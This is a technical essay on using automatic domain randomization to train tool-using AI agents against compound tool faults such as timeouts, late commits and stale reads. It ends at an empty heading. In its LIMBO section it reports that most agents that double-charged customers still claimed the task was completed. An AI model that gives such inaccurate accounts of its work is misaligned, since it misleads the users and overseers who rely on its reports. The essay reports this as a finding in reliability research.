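# Automatic domain randomization and compound faults in training tool-using agents

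## How automatic domain randomization widens fault ranges

Automatic domain randomization (ADR) trains an agent in simulated environments that grow more varied as the agent improves. OpenAI built it for a robot hand, but little in it is specific to robots, and a developer could use it to prepare a software agent for tools that sometimes fail. For example, suppose an agent calls a billing service to charge a customer for an invoice, and the call times out. If the request never reached the service, the agent needs to try again. But if the charge went through and only the confirmation was lost, trying again charges the customer twice.

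After a timeout, no response is safe in every case. A blind retry can duplicate the charge, and giving up can leave required work undone (Li, 2026, *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*). Stopping avoids a duplicate but leaves it uncertain whether the action happened (Xu, 2026, *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*). The original call may have failed before doing anything, may still be running, or may have finished without yet showing up when the agent looks (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026, *RetryBench*). A plain retry is right only if the call failed, but the agent sees the same timeout in all three cases. It would be better for the agent to first meet this situation in training than while charging a real customer.

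### Tools, faults and severity

A tool-using agent is a language model that acts by calling programs. It writes a tool's name and arguments, other software executes the call, and the result comes back as text. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model in which the agent's actions change the state of a world it sees only in part. In tool use, the hidden part includes the health of every service behind the tools. After the failed charge, the agent knows little more than what it asked for and that no answer came.

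A fault here is a departure from normal tool behaviour that the training environment introduces on purpose. Examples are timeouts, stale reads, where a query returns data from before the latest change, and rate limits, where a service refuses a call because it has received too many. A fault's severity is how strong or frequent it is, and the training programme can raise it.

One kind of severity is how often faults occur. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) uses seven classes of fault and a single intensity setting, from 0 to 0.5, that controls their frequency at each eligible tool step. Because the setting applies to each step, longer tasks are more likely to encounter a fault. If each step has an independent 10% chance of a fault, a three-step task has a 27% chance of at least one fault, and a ten-step task has a 65% chance.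 The mix of fault types is a separate choice. In the fault-injection protocol of *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), 30% of the injected faults are timeouts, 25% are internal server errors and 20% are rate limits, with network failures and damaged responses making up the rest. Severity can also be a duration, such as how many seconds out of date a read is.

One reason not to train at full severity from the start is that faults can get in the way of learning the task itself. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) offers some evidence of this. In its experiment, tools failed at random during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, and the model was then tested without failures. A model with 3 billion parameters learned about as well with up to 5% of calls failing as with none. At 10%, it learned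 more slowly and finished with a clearly lower success rate. The failure-free test could measure only how much the faults hurt learning, not whether they made the agent more robust. The experiment also covered only one small model and one very simple fault (an error message that the tool is unavailable), so the 5% figure should not be carried over to other agents.

The usual answer is curriculum learning, which *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) describes as giving the agent easier tasks first and harder ones later, so that it builds on what it has already learned. The paper is mainly about a related method, domain randomization. A robot trained in one simulator tends to pick up that simulator's quirks, so the trainer randomizes friction, masses, delays and other parameters for each episode, in the hope that reality falls within the range covered.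 Zhou and colleagues have applied domain randomization to tool use with a fixed set of perturbations. Automatic domain randomization (ADR) combines the two ideas by randomizing the environment and using the agent's performance to set how wide the randomization should be.

### The algorithm

The original description is by Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*. It treats an environment as a list of d numbers, λ = (λ₁, λ₂, …), one for each property that the simulator can vary. In the robot's case these included the size of the cube, friction and the latency of the motors. Each parameter has a lower limit φᵢᴸ and an upper limit φᵢᴴ, and ADR draws its value uniformly between them, independently of all the others. The distribution over whole environments is therefore a product of uniform distributions:

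P(λ) = ∏ᵢ U(φᵢᴸ, φᵢᴴ)

The permitted environments fill a rectangle when there are two parameters and a d-dimensional box when there are d parameters, so ADR has 2d limits to move.

At the start the box has no size at all. For the robot's control policy, the program that chose the hand's movements, both limits of each parameter sat at the value that matched the calibrated simulation. OpenAI's *Solving Rubik’s Cube with a robot hand* (2019), the announcement for general readers, calls this "a single, nonrandomized environment". The agent learns the basic task there. ADR then repeats the following loop:

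1. Pick one parameter at random, and pick its lower or upper limit with equal probability.
2. Fix the parameter at that limit, draw every other parameter from its current range, and run the agent in the resulting environment.
3. Store the score in a buffer that belongs to that limit.
4. Once the buffer holds m scores, take their average, empty the buffer, and compare the average with two thresholds. If it is at least t_H, move the limit outward by a step Δ. If it is t_L or less, move the limit inward by Δ. Otherwise leave the limit where it is.

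Steps 1 and 2 make up the boundary test. The comparison in step 4 is the gate, the rule that determines from average performance whether a range grows, stays the same or shrinks. Each limit has its own gate, so the scheme is a per-dimension expansion. The printed pseudocode adds Δ after a pass, but for a lower limit Δ must be subtracted, because adding it would narrow the range. *Learning to Grasp the Ungraspable with Emergent Extrinsic Dexterity* (2022) gives the step for an upper limit. After a pass, the next iteration draws the parameter from U(φᵢᴸ, φᵢᴴ + Δ) instead of U(φᵢᴸ, φᵢᴴ).

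When ADR tests the largest cube in step 2, it draws the other parameters from their current ranges rather than fixing them at their normal values. Late in training, the test may therefore also involve slippery fingers and slow motors. *DeXtreme* (2022), a later robot-hand project with its own version of ADR, states that the remaining dimensions follow the same uniform distribution as in training. *HORIZON* (2026), a more recent curriculum, makes a similar choice for whole groups of parameters. In its focused mode, it advances one group at a time and leaves the others at the ranges they had reached, so that a new failure can be traced to the group that moved.

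For the robot's policy, Akkaya and colleagues set m to 240, Δ to 0.02, t_H to 20 and t_L to 10. The score was the number of goals that the hand reached in a row, and an episode ended at 50. A range could grow when the average run was 20 goals. This standard required acceptable performance, well short of mastery, and suited a setting in which the worst outcome was a dropped cube. Half of all episodes were boundary tests, whose data OpenAI also used for training. In the other half, ADR drew every parameter from its range and used the episode only for training.

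The steps were small. The simulator multiplied the normal cube size by e^(0.15λ), so raising λ by one step of 0.02 made the largest cube about 0.3% larger. Other parameters had their own formulas, so the same step size could be used for quantities as different as mass and delay.

To follow the growth of the box, the paper defines an ADR entropy:

H = (1/d) · Σᵢ log(φᵢᴴ − φᵢᴸ)

This is the average natural logarithm of the range widths, in nats per dimension. It follows from the general definition of entropy because the probability density inside a uniform box is one divided by the box's volume. Dividing by d allows comparison between setups with different numbers of parameters. A value of 0 means the typical width (the geometric mean) is 1, and a negative value means it is below 1, as *EigenDEXplore* (2026), which uses ADR on a robot hand, also explains. The formula gives minus infinity while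 any range has zero width, so the number is useful only once every range has opened.

ADR entropy (H) measures only the amount of variety, so it stays the same if one range doubles while another halves. It also has no term for performance. A rise in H shows that the agent did well enough to widen some ranges, but not how well it performs in any particular part of the space the ranges define.

Later projects have kept the name but changed the details. *DeXtreme* gives 40% of its parallel environments to boundary tests and shrinks a range only when the average falls below 5. *ADEPT* (2026) departs further from the original by moving gravity, a damping setting and the required precision from easy to hard together, in 50 increments. All three advance one increment when the running success rate exceeds 0.4, so none has its own threshold.

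### What it achieved on the robot hand

The main task was to solve a Rubik's cube with one robot hand, after training only in simulation. Ordinary software worked out the moves, and the trained policy had to carry them out without dropping the cube. Akkaya and colleagues gave each policy ten trials on the real hand with the same scramble. Solving it took 26 face rotations and 17 flips of the whole cube, each counted as one success, for a maximum of 43. After two weeks of training, a policy with hand-tuned ranges averaged 1.8 successes and one with ADR averaged 3.8. The best policy, which OpenAI trained with ADR for months, averaged 26.8. It got through half of the scramble in six trials and all of it in two, which gives the 60% and 20% in OpenAI's announcement. In those trials, sensors built into the cube measured the angles of its faces. When cameras were used to measure the angles instead,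 the average fell to 12.8 and no trial reached the end.

The best policy's training ranges had an entropy of 0.479 nats per dimension, compared with at most −0.569 for the hand-tuned ranges, so the typical range was at least 2.9 times as wide. The wider ranges can't be credited with the whole improvement, because the best policy also had far more training and went through several changes of network and simulator. An easier task, in which the hand had to turn a block to one target orientation after another, gives a cleaner comparison. Two policies were each trained for just under 14 days, with identical settings apart from the environments. On the real robot, the policy with hand-tuned ranges reached 2.7 goals in a row and the ADR policy reached 13.3.

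Widening the ranges gradually also sped up training. In a further experiment, run entirely in simulation, Akkaya and colleagues trained new policies from scratch on fixed ranges taken from various stages of ADR. ADR learned much faster than any of these, and training took longer on wider fixed ranges. This is the best argument for using a curriculum on tool faults as well, although it comes from a quite different kind of agent.

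"Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand" hypothesizes that variety helps because a policy with memory cannot memorize a separate solution for each of countless environments, so it learns to work out during the episode which environment it is in. The measurements in simulation fit this hypothesis. Flips of the cube became about 1.6 seconds faster over the course of an episode, and slowed down again after the experimenters wiped the policy's memory. A software agent with the same ability would notice early in a task that a service's reads are slow, and allow for this when a charge times out. Whether ADR would produce that behaviour in a language model is an open question.

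ADR can only widen what the simulator contains. Akkaya and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they added random disturbances to the simulation to stand in for physical effects they had not modelled. The same limit applies to tool-using agents, so if a sandbox has no writes that take effect late, widening its fault ranges will not prepare an agent for them.

### One widening step with tool faults

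An agent environment needs its own parameters, and this example uses four. LIMBO, Li's test sandbox of simulated services, gives an idea of realistic sizes. In LIMBO, a timed-out write may still take effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it or, in a harsher mode, between 40 seconds and two hours after. Searches for tickets and sent mail lag by 120 seconds, and the list of posts on one social platform lags by 180. A rate-limited call returns a refusal with a wait time. LIMBO fixes these values for each fault or service, whereas a curriculum would turn them into ranges. The table gives each parameter a severity scale from 0 to 1, an illustrative maximum, and a step of 0.05.

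| Parameter | What it controls | Value at severity 1 | Current upper limit | One step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout rate | Share of write calls that time out | 40% | 10% (severity 0.25) | 2 points |
| Commit delay | Time before a timed-out write takes effect, if it ever does | 300 s | 60 s (severity 0.20) | 15 s |
| Read lag | How far a query's results are behind | 300 s | 120 s (severity 0.40) | 15 s |
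| Rate-limit frequency | Share of calls that the service refuses | 40% | 20% (severity 0.50) | 2 points |

The lower limits stay at zero. A timeout rate cannot be negative, and keeping zero in the range means the agent continues to see working tools. Fixing the lower limits leaves four gates instead of eight. A logarithmic scale would be better for delays of up to two hours, because with equal steps in seconds, very long waits would take up almost the whole scale.

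Li counts an episode as an exactly-once success if every required effect is in place at the end, no effect happened more often than it should have, and the agent damaged no unrelated record. A double charge still counts as a duplicate even if it is refunded. An episode can score 1 if it meets this standard and 0 if it does not, and the gate can widen a range at an average of 90% and shrink it at 70%. In the 2019 work, Akkaya and colleagues similarly scored the vision system by the share of images on which every estimate was close enough, with thresholds of 70% and 30%.

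Suppose ADR picks the upper limit of the timeout rate to test. It sets the rate to that limit, 10%, and draws the other parameters at random. The first test might have a commit delay of 12 seconds, a read lag of 95 seconds and a rate-limit frequency of 4%. The next test of the same limit keeps the 10% timeout rate, but the other values are now 51 seconds, 30 seconds and 17%. After 240 such episodes the buffer is full. If 221 of them were successes, the average is 92.1%, and ADR raises the upper limit from 10% to 12%. Raising it takes at least 216 successes. With 169 to 215 the limit would have stayed at 10%, and with 168 or fewer it would have dropped to 8%.

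ADR entropy rises slightly. Before the step, the four widths were 0.25, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.50, and their logarithms averaged −1.15. Widening the first from 0.25 to 0.30 raises the average to −1.11.

Filling four buffers of 240 results takes 960 boundary tests. If half of all episodes are boundary tests, one round of decisions takes about 1,920 episodes. Going from severity 0 to 1 takes 20 steps, so the whole curriculum needs at least 38,400 episodes, and usually more because some gates won't open at the first attempt.

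In the robot's training, the cube keeps its size for the whole episode, but a tool-using agent with a timeout rate of 10% often encounters no timeouts in a short task. Fixing a fault's frequency at its limit therefore makes the fault more likely but doesn't guarantee that the agent encounters it.

If the other three gates open in the same round, the upper limits become 12%, 75 seconds, 135 seconds and 22%, and ADR starts to draw training environments from the whole larger box. Some of these environments will contain compound faults. A compound fault is two or more faults, or a fault and a hidden state of the service, that occur in one episode and affect the same outcome. In the invoice example, the charge can take effect even though the call times out. The agent sensibly asks for a list of the customer's recent charges before it tries again. It finds the charge and stops if the list is up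 to date, but if the list is two minutes behind, the agent finds nothing and charges the customer a second time. The stale list would have done no harm without the timeout, because the agent would have received confirmation of the charge and had no reason to check the list.

In this example, the gates for timeout rate and read lag have both opened, each based on 240 episodes in which the other parameter was sampled from its range. Muratore and colleagues note that drawing every parameter independently keeps such methods simple but severely limits what they can express, including correlations between parameters. For an agent that handles payments, the practical question is whether it can pass every boundary test and still fail on a combination of faults.

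## What a boundary test detects and what it averages away

A boundary test produces a single average, which can stay high even when the agent fails every time on a small set of combinations. The rule for the gate determines how small the set has to be.

### The pass condition

Suppose each episode scores 1 or 0, as in the invoice example, and ADR has fixed one parameter at its limit. The agent succeeds there for most values of the other parameters, but always fails when those values fall in some particular part of their ranges. If a random draw lands in that part with probability q, the expected average is 1 − q, and the gate opens when

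1 − q ≥ t_H

So the gate tolerates any failing share up to 1 − t_H. Akkaya and colleagues do not state this condition, which is derived here from their algorithm. The two worked examples below are also new.

A boundary test is good at detecting widespread damage. If a long read lag makes the agent fail whatever the other settings are, q is 1 and the range stops growing. The test also detects some interactions. If a long read lag does harm only when the commit delay is in the upper half of its range, the average drops to 0.5, which is too low for most gates. But when a failure requires a narrower combination of settings, the average may stay above the threshold, in which case the range widens.

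A policy can meet the thresholds in actual use despite many failures. For example, a control policy for the robot hand could always drop the cube immediately in environments that make up 60% of the tests and still average the required 20 goals by reaching all 50 in the rest. The table gives the same calculation for other gates, assuming a perfect score outside the failing part.

| Gate | Average needed to widen | Largest failing share that passes |
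|---|---|---|
| Control policy, Akkaya and colleagues | 20 of 50 goals | 60% |
| Vision system, Akkaya and colleagues | 70% of images | 30% |
| Choice of grasps, *Learning to Grasp the Ungraspable with Emergent Extrinsic Dexterity* | just over 80% of attempts | just under 20% |
| Invoice agent | 90% of episodes | 10% |

OpenAI's strongest policy for turning the block averaged 32 goals over ten trials on the real robot, but the individual results were uneven: 50 (four times), 43, 41, 13, 12, 6 and 5. These trials all used the same robot, so randomized parameters don't explain the spread. A gate that uses only the mean would give the same result if every trial had scored 32.

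Chance makes the gate a little more lenient than its formula alone would make it. If the true success rate at a limit is 78% and the threshold is 80%, a buffer of 240 episodes still passes about a quarter of the time. A near miss leaves the limit unchanged, so it can be tested again, and the chance that at least one of five attempts passes is roughly three in four.

### A corner that passes every test

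Suppose two severities, x and y, each range from 0 to 1. They could be the commit delay and the read lag, with 1 meaning 300 seconds. Suppose also that the agent fails when both exceed 0.9 and succeeds otherwise, and that the threshold is 0.8.

Both ranges grow to 0.9 because the agent never fails up to that point. Above 0.9 the agent fails some tests, but too few to stop the growth. At full range, the boundary test for x fixes x at 1 and draws y from the whole scale. In nine tests out of ten, y is 0.9 or less and the agent succeeds. The average score is 0.9, so the gate would open again if the scale went any further. The test for y gives the same result, although the agent would score 0 on a test with both severities at 1.

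A stricter threshold doesn't necessarily help. The invoice agent's expected score equals its 90% threshold, so it passes the test slightly more than half the time, and ADR can repeat the test until the agent passes.

If ADR draws every parameter at random, 1 training episode in 100 has both severities above 0.9. If the failure needs three severities above 0.9, only 1 training episode in 1,000 falls in the corner, and each boundary test scores 0.99. In a buffer of 240 tests, that is two or three failures, which look much like ordinary mistakes. In general, a corner that needs k parameters in the top fraction w of their ranges lowers the boundary score by w^(k−1) and takes up w^k of the randomly drawn episodes. Each extra fault therefore makes the corner harder to notice and gives the agent less practice with it.

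Testing random combinations after training has the same problem unless the sample is large. The grasping project, for example, tested its finished policies on 100 environments drawn from the full ranges that ADR had reached. A sample of that size has a 37% chance of missing a corner that contains 1 in 100 environments, and a 90% chance of missing one that contains 1 in 1,000.

### A range that stops too early

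The gate can also make the opposite error. Suppose the agent succeeds when x + y is at most 1 and fails otherwise. This could happen if the agent had to settle the invoice within 300 seconds of a timeout. A late charge appears in the list only after the commit delay and then the read lag have passed. If the two delays add up to more than 300 seconds, the agent finds nothing by its deadline and charges the customer again.

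Let both ranges grow equally from 0 to an upper limit b. While b is 0.5 or less, no combination adds up to more than 1. Above 0.5, the boundary test for x fixes it at b, and the agent succeeds only if y is at most 1 − b. Because y is uniform between 0 and b, the expected score is (1 − b)/b. With a threshold of 0.8, the gate opens as long as

(1 − b)/b ≥ 0.8, which means b ≤ 1/1.8 ≈ 0.556

Growth stops there, at about 167 seconds for each delay. (With steps of 0.05, the limits would settle around 0.55 or 0.60.) The agent could have handled a read lag of 270 seconds (0.9) if the commit delay was at most 30 seconds, but it never practises this because no lag in training exceeds 167 seconds. The box contains only about 60% of the combinations the agent can handle.

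The box still contains failures. The combinations that add up to more than 1 form a triangle in its upper corner, with two sides of length 2b − 1, or 0.111. The triangle has an area of 0.0062 and the box an area of 0.309, so the agent fails in 2% of the box.

Raising the threshold reduces failures inside the box but excludes more of the combinations that the agent can handle. A threshold of 1 stops growth at b = 0.5, where the box contains no failures but leaves out half of the combinations that the agent can handle. With a threshold of 0.5, growth continues to b = 0.667. The box then covers 78% of the combinations that the agent can handle, but the agent fails in 12.5% of the box.

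ADR draws each parameter independently from its own range, so the permitted combinations always form a box. If the ranges allow 0.9 of one fault and 0.9 of the other, they also allow both at once. No choice of limits can allow either fault to be severe while excluding cases where both are. Letting the ranges grow unequally doesn't solve this. A box with read lags up to 0.9 and commit delays up to 0.125 would satisfy both gates, but the agent would never practise a long commit delay. Permitting a set of combinations that isn't a box requires joint expansion, with gates that test pairs of faults.

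### The case for separate gates

ADR does train the agent on combinations of faults. Once two ranges have opened, every ordinary training episode draws from both, so the agent can learn to handle cases where both parameters are near their limits, even if no boundary test targets that combination.

Boundary tests add to this practice when their data are also used for training. In the invoice example with four gates, half of the boundary tests fix one of the two parameters that form the 1-in-100 corner, and each of these has a 10% chance of landing in it. If boundary tests make up half of all episodes, about 3.3% of episodes fall in the corner, or around 62 in a round of 1,920. That may well be enough for an agent to learn to wait longer before it retries.

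It also may not be enough. An agent that fails everywhere in this corner loses only about 3% of its average reward, so the pressure to improve there is weak. The remedy could even lower the average, for instance if waiting longer made the agent miss deadlines on ordinary tasks.

Testing each limit separately also takes far fewer episodes than testing combinations. Akkaya and colleagues list about three dozen randomizations for the Rubik's cube policy. With 36 parameters, each with a lower and an upper limit, ADR has 72 limits to test. There are 2,520 ways to put two different parameters at a limit together, and about 69 billion corners with every parameter at a limit. At 240 episodes each, testing every single limit takes 17,280 episodes and testing every pair takes 604,800. A tool environment with four faults has only four upper limits and six pairs, but the number of pairs grows quickly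 as a developer adds faults and services.

On the real robot hand, ADR did much better than hand-tuned ranges after equal training time. In the grasping project, the policy trained with ADR picked up its objects in 78% of attempts on a real robot, compared with 33% for a policy trained in one fixed environment. Both results show that ADR improves average performance, but neither project tested whether some rare combination always failed.

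The last argument is that strong interactions may be uncommon. Statisticians often assume that single factors and a few pairs account for most of what a system does. In *A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design*, Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer (2003) examined 66 measured outcomes from 27 published experiments on engineering processes such as welding, spray coating and making light bulbs. They calculated how much of the variation in each outcome between settings came from interactions. The share was about a quarter or less for 35 outcomes and more than half for 21. These shares are probably somewhat too high, because the method can count random error as interaction, but they are still a poor basis for assuming that interactions are negligible. Only measurements on agents can show whether interactions between tool faults are weak, as in the 35 outcomes, or strong,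 as in the 21.

### One factor at a time

Whether to test factors separately or together is an old question in statistics. Fisher (1926), in *The arrangement of field experiments*, called it "wholly mistaken" to think that a field trial should address one question at a time, and argued for what statisticians now call factorial experiments. A full factorial experiment runs every combination of the chosen settings, such as each fertilizer with each variety of wheat. Every plot then provides information about both the fertilizer and the variety, and the results show whether one changes the effect of the other.

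The statistician George Box described an experiment at the bearing manufacturer SKF in which two changes had a much larger effect together than separately. The standard bearings had a life of 18 units. Changing the heat treatment of the inner ring raised it to 21, and changing the shape of the outer ring raised it to 23. If the effects were additive, both changes together would have given 26. The actual result was 106, so the interaction added 80 units, ten times the two separate gains combined. An engineer who tested each change alone would have found only the two small gains.

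ADR would have done better than that engineer because a boundary test lets the other factors vary, while a strict one-at-a-time design keeps them at their standard values. With the new heat treatment fixed and the ring shape chosen at random, the average life would be 63.5, halfway between 21 and 106. This is far above the standard life, so the average reflects the effect of the combination. But nobody could tell from that average alone that nearly all of the gain depends on the ring shape.

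Walker (1938), in *Factorial Designs in Agricultural Experiments*, says that varying the other factors gives conclusions a "wider inductive basis" than holding them constant. A boundary test has this benefit, because an agent that passes with the timeout rate at its limit has done so across many read lags and commit delays. Walker also points out that factorial designs show how factors act together, which single-factor experiments cannot. ADR collects data that could show this, but the gate doesn't use them that way. The gate also loses some of the efficiency Fisher wanted, because each score counts towards only one limit, even though every parameter has a known value in that episode.

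Sensitivity analysis studies how much a model's output depends on each of its inputs, usually by moving one input at a time away from a central value. In *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, Saltelli and Annoni (2010) use geometry to argue against this practice. If the input ranges form a cube, all the points tested this way lie inside the largest ball that fits in the cube. With two inputs, the ball is a circle that covers 79% of the square. With ten inputs, it covers 0.25% of the cube, so the analysis leaves 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored, as Saltelli (2016) puts it.

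ADR's boundary tests cover the whole surface of the box, including areas near its corners. If one of ten parameters is fixed at its limit, there is a 61% chance that at least one of the other nine is in the top tenth of its range. ADR therefore tests many severe combinations, but each particular pair comes up in only about 10% of the tests at a given limit, and the gate averages those results with the rest.

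Frey and colleagues found that changing one factor at a time can work surprisingly well. Their experimenter starts with one combination of settings, changes one factor, keeps the change if the result is the best so far, then moves to the next factor. They simulated this adaptive method on the data from the 27 experiments and compared it with orthogonal arrays, which are balanced selections from the full set of combinations. In the experiments where interactions were dominant, the adaptive method achieved 80% of the possible improvement on average when measurements had no random error, while the arrays achieved only 39%. The adaptive method still did better in these experiments when random error was as large as the effects of the factors.

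The method does best when interactions are strong, even though it cannot identify them. This is probably because it judges each change in combination with the settings it has already chosen, so it can still benefit from an interaction. Frey and colleagues offered this only as a possible explanation in 2003. Frey (2008), in *Adaptive One Factor at a Time Experiments*, later reported that the method has a high probability of exploiting interactions between two factors, especially large ones.

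Although ADR is also adaptive, this result doesn't count in its favour, because the two methods have different goals. An engineer who wants a better coating needs only one good combination of settings, while someone who trains an agent for a billing service wants it to handle every combination within the permitted ranges. Frey and colleagues note that their method can't separate out interactions or guarantee finding the best settings. They used no more than six factors in any experiment and advise against applying their figures to larger systems.

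### When the blind spot matters

A corner that is rare in training may be more common in use. Because ADR draws severities independently, a given pair are both in their top tenth in only 1% of ordinary training episodes. Delays in real services often occur together, for example when an overloaded database slows both reads and writes. If that put both severities in their top tenth 5% of the time, the agent would meet the corner five times as often as in ordinary training, and no boundary score would change. But if the two faults hardly ever occur together in the real service, failure in that corner may be acceptable.

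How acceptable depends on the damage. A dropped cube costs little, but a duplicate charge takes a customer's money, and a simple success rate counts it the same as an invoice left unpaid. A developer can build the difference into the score, for example by giving 1 for a success, 0 for an ordinary failure and −c for a duplicate. If duplicates occur in a share q of the tests and all the others succeed, the average is 1 − q(1 + c), and the gate opens only if

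q ≤ (1 − t_H)/(1 + c)

With a threshold of 0.8 and c = 9, the largest share of duplicates that still passes the test falls from 20% to 2%. This would stop the ranges from expanding all the way to the two-way corner, where q is 10%. The three-way corner, where q is 1%, would still pass.

A developer could also examine the individual test results behind the average. In the two-way example, about 24 of the 240 tests in a buffer fail, and in every failure the other fault's severity is above 0.9. Sorting the results by that severity would make the pattern obvious. The published algorithm adds only the score to the buffer, so the developer would have to record the other parameter values as well, which adds almost no overhead. For the three-way corner, a buffer of the same size contains only two or three failures, too few to show a clear pattern, so the developer would need to run more tests with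 all three faults set to high severity.

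## Modelling a timeout that can lead to a duplicate write

ADR can make timeouts more frequent, but a timeout leads to a duplicate charge only if something sends the charge again and the service carries out both requests. If the simulator leaves out either step, the agent never encounters a duplicate, however often its calls time out.

### Where a duplicate comes from

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, separate what happened in the outside world from what the agent's software observed. They define a duplicated effect as two attempts at the same operation that both take effect. In the invoice example, the environment produces the timeout and determines whether the charge went through, which is hidden from the agent. The agent, or the software that runs it, makes the second attempt. The tool's contract, the rules for how the service handles requests,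 then determines whether the customer pays twice.

Some simulators don't model whether a call that timed out took effect. The fault injector in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) imitates a dropped call by making the agent wait and never passes the call to the tool, so a retry cannot duplicate anything. Li notes that several other benchmarks with injected failures, including ReliabilityBench, measure whether the agent completes its task but don't track whether a failed write took effect.

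Because of this gap, ADR's gate can pass an agent that would make duplicate charges. Suppose a task has three charges, the timeout rate is at its maximum of 40%, and the agent always retries immediately, with every retry succeeding. If timed-out charges never take effect, the agent scores 100% and the range keeps growing. If half of them take effect, the timeout rate is still 40%, but each charge has a 20% chance of going through twice, and the agent finishes without a duplicate in 51% of episodes (0.8³). Making every timed-out charge take effect doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that never retries would then score 100%.

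An agent doesn't always make a second attempt, either. In *AGIBenchmark*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave fifteen open-weight models tasks in which an operation returned an ambiguous status. When the operation had taken effect, the models completed 67 of 180 episodes, close to the 70 of 180 they completed without the ambiguity. When it had not taken effect, they completed only 14 of 180. In 235 of the 310 episodes where the ambiguous reply appeared, the agent neither checked nor retried successfully. These agents mostly left work undone, which a count of duplicates would not show.

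An experiment by Xu shows how the contract affects whether a repeated request causes a duplicate write. The simpler configurations repeated a request after its response was lost or late. All 66 requests that added an alert or updated a ticket took effect twice. None of the 34 that moved a case to its next state did, because the service checked the case's current state and rejected the second request. Xu counted repeated ticket updates as duplicates, but a second update can leave the same final value, so a developer also has to decide whether to count it.

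### LIMBO's twelve faults

LIMBO, Li's sandbox, is the most detailed model of these faults so far. It simulates six services: social media posts, billing, tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Its twelve kinds of task include charging two or three customers and then notifying the finance team. In each faulty episode, LIMBO attaches one fault to a particular write, so the same fault occurs at the same point for every model. A ledger records every effect the services carry out, and the grader checks the ledger and the final state of the services instead of relying on the agent's account.

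| Fault | What the agent receives | What happens to the write | Safe recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed request | Timeout | Never executes | Check, then send again |
| Lost acknowledgement | Timeout | Executes, but the reply never arrives | Check, then move on |
| Late commit, fixed delay | Timeout | Executes 90 seconds after sending | Repeat with the same key, or wait and ask a person |
| Late commit, variable delay | Timeout | Executes 40 seconds to 2 hours after sending | Repeat with the same key |
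| Server error, no effect | Error 500 | Never executes | Check, then send again |
| Server error, hidden effect | Error 500 | Executes | Check, then move on |
| Partial batch | Timeout | First half executes | Check, then send only the missing rows |
| Redelivery | Success | Executes twice | Send a key with the first attempt |
| Temporary unavailability | Error 503 | Never executes | Retry |
| Rate limit | Refusal with a wait time | Never executes | Wait, then retry |
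| Outage | Repeated error 503 | Never executes | Stop and report |
| Renamed argument | Error 400 | Never executes | Correct the call |

The agent can't distinguish the first four faults from one another when the timeout arrives. In a redelivery, the network delivers one request twice, so a duplicate can occur even though the agent sent the request only once and saw no error. The last column refers to idempotency keys, which are identifiers that an agent sends with a write so that the service carries it out at most once.

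Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models from five providers. Six of these were frontier models, the most capable group in the study. They produced a duplicate in 0.5% of lost-acknowledgement episodes, 56% of late commits and 74% of redeliveries. Two weaker models produced duplicates in 18% of lost-acknowledgement episodes. (Li left the ninth model out of the pooled figures because it had completed only part of the design.)

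Frontier models do well on lost acknowledgements because they usually check before they retry. In a late commit, the same check finds nothing because the write has not executed yet. Of the 297 late-commit episodes in which an agent sent the write again within a minute, 69% ended with a duplicate. In another 123 episodes the agent waited at least a minute, and all of them ended with a duplicate. Nearly all of these agents were using a service whose queries lag. They waited for the documented lag but counted it from the error, when the original write had not yet executed.

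Most agents didn't report the duplicate write. In Li's main experiment, 1,279 episodes had a duplicate, and 90% of them ended with the agent reporting the task as completed.

The wording of the task also affects how often agents duplicate writes. Each of Li's tasks ended with a request for every action to happen exactly once. When Li removed that sentence for six of the models, duplicates rose from 58% to 71% after late commits, and from 12% to 22% after faults that an immediate check can resolve. An agent trained with this reminder in every prompt could therefore look more careful than it would be without the reminder.

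One of LIMBO's results comes close to the compound fault in the invoice example. Li looked at lost acknowledgements where the agent had checked before sending the write again. The duplicate rate was 13.4% when the query results lagged and 0.8% when they were up to date. This fits the idea that a stale read leads the agent to repeat a completed write even though it checked first. But the two rates come from different services and writes, so the lag may not explain all of the difference.

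The agent produced fewer duplicates when it had no way to check whether a write had gone through (13%) than when it could check with an up-to-date query (28%) or a lagging one (31%). When they couldn't check, frontier agents asked a simulated human operator, who could see what had happened, in 87% of cases. Lagging queries returned false answers, which these agents trusted.

LIMBO injects only one fault per episode. Its results cover a fault combined with a property of the service, such as a lagging query, but not two injected faults together. They can't show, for example, whether a rate limit on the check makes a lost acknowledgement more dangerous.

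### Why checking cannot settle a late commit

Li proves that if the delay has no known limit, no amount of checking can establish that a timed-out write without a key will never execute. The proof compares a case where a timed-out charge never executes with one where it executes after a long delay δ. Until the late charge appears in the query results, the agent sees a timeout followed by lists without the charge in both cases.

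Now take any agent that always completes the task in the world where the charge never executes, and does so within some time T. It can only succeed by sending the charge again. In the world with the late charge, it has seen exactly the same evidence up to that moment, so it sends the charge again there too. The original then goes through as well, and the customer pays twice. If λ is the lag of the queries, this is certain to happen whenever

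δ > T + λ

For example, if the agent always finishes within 10 minutes and queries lag by 2 minutes, any delay of more than 12 minutes leads to a duplicate. The agent can avoid the duplicate only by giving up the guarantee that it will finish, for instance by asking a person or reporting the charge as uncertain. A curriculum that includes such delays therefore has to allow for tasks that no policy can complete on its own.

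If the service guarantees a maximum delay Δ, however, the agent can wait Δ + λ after the timeout, check once, and trust the answer. With a maximum delay of 90 seconds and a lag of 120 seconds, the wait is three and a half minutes.

Li's other proposition is that keys are sufficient. Suppose the service executes each key at most once, returns the original result for repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. The agent can then repeat the request with the same key until it receives an acknowledgement. Because all copies carry the same key, at most one has an effect, and the acknowledgement shows that at least one did. This works for every hidden outcome in the table, including redelivery.

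### Waiting and keys in practice

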